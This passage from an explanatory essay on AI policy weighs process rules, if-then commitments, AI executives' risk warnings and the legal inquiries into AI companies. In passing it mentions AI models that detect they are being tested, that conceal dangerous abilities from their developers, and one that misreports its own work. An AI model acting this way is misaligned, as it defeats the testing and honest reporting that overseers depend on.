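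Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI. *Process* rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report incidents, pay for independent risk assessments and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules. The paper lists 15 process measures. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

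They also compare AI with earlier disputes by printing three unlabelled quotations that call for more evidence and inviting readers to guess which is about AI. In one, a doctor tells Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI safety bill.

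The quotations sound alike, but people use the same words in good and bad arguments. By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had reviewed studies of more than a million men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. A legislator who asked for it in 2024 was right that it was missing, but may still have been wrong about what to do.

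The case for evidence-based policy is also more moderate than the comparison suggests. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others say that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments, which leaves room for lighter rules. Many people who take this view want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers from being sued. They also want studies of *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Without such studies, a government might restrict a chatbot for giving out information that people can already find in a library.

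Casper and colleagues point out that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties it did not mention, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The two camps also agree on many measures.

They disagree more about restrictions. Acting on a false alarm can do harm, as the 1976 swine flu programme did. A needless limit on AI could delay new medicines or better diagnosis. But the harm is not always so great. The early rules on recombinant DNA, for example, seem to have delayed research only briefly.

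Process rules cost less, but Casper and colleagues may be too confident when they call the downside of registering models "practically negligible". Paperwork is a bigger burden for a small firm than for Google, and companies can comply with a reporting rule while telling the government very little. An independent assessor may also learn little from testing a model that detects that it is being tested.

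Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, favours a compromise called an *if-then commitment*. A company or government decides in advance that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, then specific protections must be in place. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to store it securely enough that terrorists couldn't steal it. People who disagree about whether AI will ever become that dangerous can still agree on the rule, since developers have to do little unless the ability appears.

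This resembles the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits. But the treaty's members reviewed the evidence together, whereas AI companies have so far set most of their own thresholds, and outsiders do not verify them. Transformer argues that the law should make companies keep their promises without dictating what they promise. Such thresholds also suit biological weapons better than loss of control, because a model capable of resisting its developers might conceal the ability that is supposed to trigger the rule.

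### Are AI companies behaving like tobacco companies?

AI companies sell the product, hold much of the evidence about it and pay for a good deal of the research. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. As long as rules remain voluntary, an unresolved dispute lets the companies keep releasing models.

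The main difference is that tobacco executives publicly denied the danger, while several AI executives have warned of it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The simplest explanation for AI executives' warnings is that the executives mean what they say. Bengio and other researchers outside the companies share the worry, so executives did not need to invent it. Anthropic has also published embarrassing accounts of its own models' misconduct. A person can believe a technology is dangerous and still build it because they think someone less careful would otherwise build it first.

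AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, published a less charitable reading. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings distract politicians from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and create the impression that only the companies understand AI well enough to control it. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

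Kayser-Bril's best evidence that executives are insincere about AI risk is that some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of those who did observed it. A sincere executive might also have carried on, however, if he saw no point in stopping alone. The evidence for sincerity is ambiguous too. OpenAI lost sales by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but its reasons could also have been commercial, since a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

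The sequence of events in Brussels also does not show that the warnings caused the weaker law. Companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against strict rules, and a government that took extinction seriously could just as easily have made the law stricter. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement among executives is unlikely. He supposes they noticed that the message worked and kept using it, which they could have done while believing it.

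Charities and researchers who work on catastrophic risk also have a stake in the dispute, because they can raise money more easily while people are worried. The American government told the UN that advanced technologies would decide economic and strategic competition in this century, a view that gives it a reason to resist limits on its own companies. We can't judge how dangerous AI is from any of these motives, but they are a reason to want the underlying records. In the tobacco case, such records showed that executives had known more than they admitted.

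### What the law might uncover

American regulators have started asking for such records. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change its models.

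The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it will mainly ask whether companies misled their customers. Judge Kessler considered much the same question about cigarettes. The evidence the commission collects could show whether executives' private estimates of the danger match their public ones, but it does not have to publish that evidence.

On 12 November several non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Claims Journal* reports that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Part of their case consists of warnings by the companies' own executives, so even if those warnings began as a strategy, they are now being used against the companies.

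The suit may fail, as Wagner's did against the Large Hadron Collider, if judges find the feared harm too speculative. But physicists had always said the collider was safe, whereas these plaintiffs can quote the defendants and point to real incidents. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, as Minnesota's lawyers did in the tobacco case. Those lawyers got the tobacco companies' documents decades after scientists had agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, but these plaintiffs would get AI companies' documents while experts still disagree about the risk. The documents could include test results that outside researchers have never seen.
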